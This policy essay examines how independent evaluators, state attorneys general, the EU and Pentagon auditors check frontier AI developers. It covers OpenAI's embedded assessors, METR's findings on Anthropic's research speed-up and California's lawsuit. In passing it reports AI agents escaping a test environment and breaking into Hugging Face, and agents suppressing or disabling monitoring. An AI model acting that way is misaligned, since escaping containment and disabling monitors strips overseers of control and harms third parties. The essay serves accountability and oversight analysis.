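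Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially, but that it will pay the consulting firm Accenture for an evaluation and already runs a joint business group with the firm. A group of evaluators objected to such ties in an open letter. Even if Accenture's staff are honest, a harsh finding could cost their employer much more than the evaluation fee.

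OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, the non-profit Transluce, will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. It was due to begin a six-week pilot in early December. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether they may see more than the contract lists.

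Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was such a model. If Transluce found the same tendencies in the prototype's successor, it could tell a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the unredacted report, but not Hugging Face or the public.

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will test whether training encouraged models to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would detect a model reasoning about doing so. But according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

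METR will study misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within agreed limits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the study is narrower than the one METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Goodfire, the fourth assessor, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers debug and improve their models. This is useful, but closer to consulting than to an audit.

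Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they may ask to interview staff it has not approved in advance. That is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but Altman's promise in September did not mention a weaker first phase.

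Employees also have to be willing to talk. OpenAI fired three people in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who believe the two will be careful in interviews, and evaluators may never learn what they left out.

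### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

One instructive test of a published assurance concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The company's rules include an early warning threshold for this. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up the research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less confident. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below two and thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From Anthropic's private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, which is 1.5% below two, a much smaller gap than the uncertainty in any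 such estimate. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

The review accompanied a larger study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of model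 capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

METR established that Anthropic was more certain in public than in private about whether it had reached a warning threshold it had set itself. Readers who had only the public report could not have known this. Anthropic's sentence may still have been true. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, or roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which would put AI's contribution at a factor of about 1.7. Some of the data also comes from models that Anthropic finished after July.

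Readers still cannot check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that explaining what drives the speed-up would be "a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR had the right to disclose that the redactions affected its findings, and it listed what it could and could not discuss.

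METR cannot make Anthropic declare the threshold crossed, but it can try to persuade the company, and that may sometimes be enough. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the previous risk report and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public text along the lines the two had discussed. After the November findings, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands against its rules, though the company will still decide what that analysis concludes.

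### Authorities that can compel

On paper, the European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It may demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to source code. If it finds a serious risk, it may ask the developer to reduce it or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a developer that refuses, or that gives it misleading information, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

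The Act does not cover systems used only for military or national-security purposes, so the Commission has no authority over a military targeting platform. It also mostly excludes research done before a model reaches the market, so an experimental prototype that escapes from a test may not be covered. The Commission has had its powers for four months, and its investigations of large technology companies often take years.

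US states have acted before the federal government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are small for the companies concerned. OpenAI probably spent more than $3 million on computing just to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

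California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones.

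California's suit is largely about OpenAI's assurances to the public. Bonta's office says the company claimed to run its experiments under strict controls and constant oversight while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. In the complaint, Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He argues that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that it has investigated openly and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations.

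Bonta's office had already subpoenaed OpenAI in September and says in the complaint that it received little beyond "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and some redacted messages. If that is accurate, a state with legal power to demand documents learned less than METR's unpaid staff did by invitation. A judge can order OpenAI to hand over more, but only after months of argument.

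Suing a company over incidents it has admitted may lead its competitors to admit less. That would be risky, since Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies disclosed some breakouts only after independent researchers had discovered them. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that attorneys general elsewhere say they are investigating breaches tied to OpenAI's models, and that Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic.

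On 30 September, an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened an industry-wide probe, which does not appear to have produced a public case yet. The FTC can act against deceptive claims, and in 2023 it obtained an order that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition for five years.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September, which has no enforcement mechanism. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", but does not specify who pays the auditors or what they may see. President Trump, who presented the accord, has praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing". According to ITPro, OpenAI says its new assessments support its commitments under the accord. If a company publicly claims to meet such a commitment and does not, a regulator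 might treat the claim as deceptive, much as California is treating OpenAI's earlier assurances. Some members of Congress want to require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

### Checks on the government's own use

Civilian regulators have little say over military AI, so the government depends on its own auditors. In October, the Government Accountability Office reported that some Pentagon projects did not align with the department's own principles. The office can report such weaknesses to Congress and recommend changes, but the Pentagon may decline to make them.

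The Pentagon's inspector general can read the department's records and subpoena contractors, so the office is well placed to check how officers approve targets or whether Maven has actually stopped using Claude. But the Defense Secretary can block inquiries involving certain sensitive operations or intelligence, and must then give Congress the reasons.

Before a major weapon goes into full production, the law requires a report from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who tests such weapons under realistic conditions. This requirement works better for a missile, which stays much the same for years, than for a language model that a contractor can replace within weeks or software that never has a production stage. Hegseth also cut the office's staff by about half in May 2025.

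Congress can stop a system by refusing to fund it, but it first has to know that something is wrong. With military AI, it often depends on these three offices to find out.

### Objections to stronger checks

Developers mainly object that some information needs to stay secret. Anthropic says that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive. Both concerns are genuine, and a public report on how agents evade a monitor could teach others to do the same. These are reasons to limit publication, but a developer could still give the unredacted findings to a public authority that is bound to keep them confidential. Transluce's complete report will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee has authority over OpenAI but is hardly an outside check on it.

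Evaluators also need funding, and no source is ideal. Non-profits that refuse fees keep their independence but stay small. The Hugging Face inquiry had only three investigators, who had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they did not fully trust. Evaluators paid by developers can hire more staff but have a reason to please their clients. For example, a 2012 FTC order required Facebook to hire an outside assessor. The assessor, the accounting firm PwC, reported in 2017 that the company's privacy controls were working effectively, a year before the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Developers could instead pay into a common fund that a public body would use to hire evaluators, so that no company chose its own.

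Speed is a harder problem, because Apollo spent four months at OpenAI, about as long as a leading model stays ahead of its rivals. A developer that waited for every such review might lose its lead each time. Embedded evaluators reduce the delay because they can start while the model is still in training. A developer could also release on schedule if it published the evaluators' unresolved objections at the same time. Customers could then judge the risk themselves, but this would not protect a third party like Hugging Face.

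The best argument against giving evaluators enforcement power is that staff might then stop talking to them. Engineers may speak more freely to METR because METR cannot fine their employer or cancel their project. US aviation handles this problem by dividing the work between two agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations, while the Federal Aviation Administration makes the rules and can ground aircraft. AI evaluators could likewise remain investigators if a regulator received their findings and had the power to act on them. METR and Apollo already investigate, but no US agency clearly has that power.

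### What would count as enforcement

Nobody yet knows how good the evaluators are at finding problems a developer has missed or hidden. A developer could test this by giving a regulator a sealed list of its known internal incidents before the evaluators arrive. If the evaluators independently found 18 of 20, their failure to find further problems would be reassuring, but if they found only three, it would mean very little. Finding incidents that were not on the list would be even better evidence of their ability.

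A case would be evidence of enforcement only if an authority ordered a change the company opposed, the company made it by the deadline, and an inspector confirmed that it worked. The California case might provide this, since a court could compare OpenAI's internal records with what the company told the public. If they match, Bonta's central accusation of deception fails. If they don't, and the judge orders new controls that an outsider then tests, developers will have a strong reason to be careful about what they promise. A settlement for money alone would be much weaker evidence, because a company can treat it as a cost of doing business.

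Timing also matters, because an order that arrives three years after an incident, when the company has already retired the model, punishes the company without controlling the system. The equivalent evidence for the Pentagon would be a case where its inspector general or test office found a fault in a system, and the department therefore suspended the system before the fault killed anyone, even though commanders wanted to keep using it.
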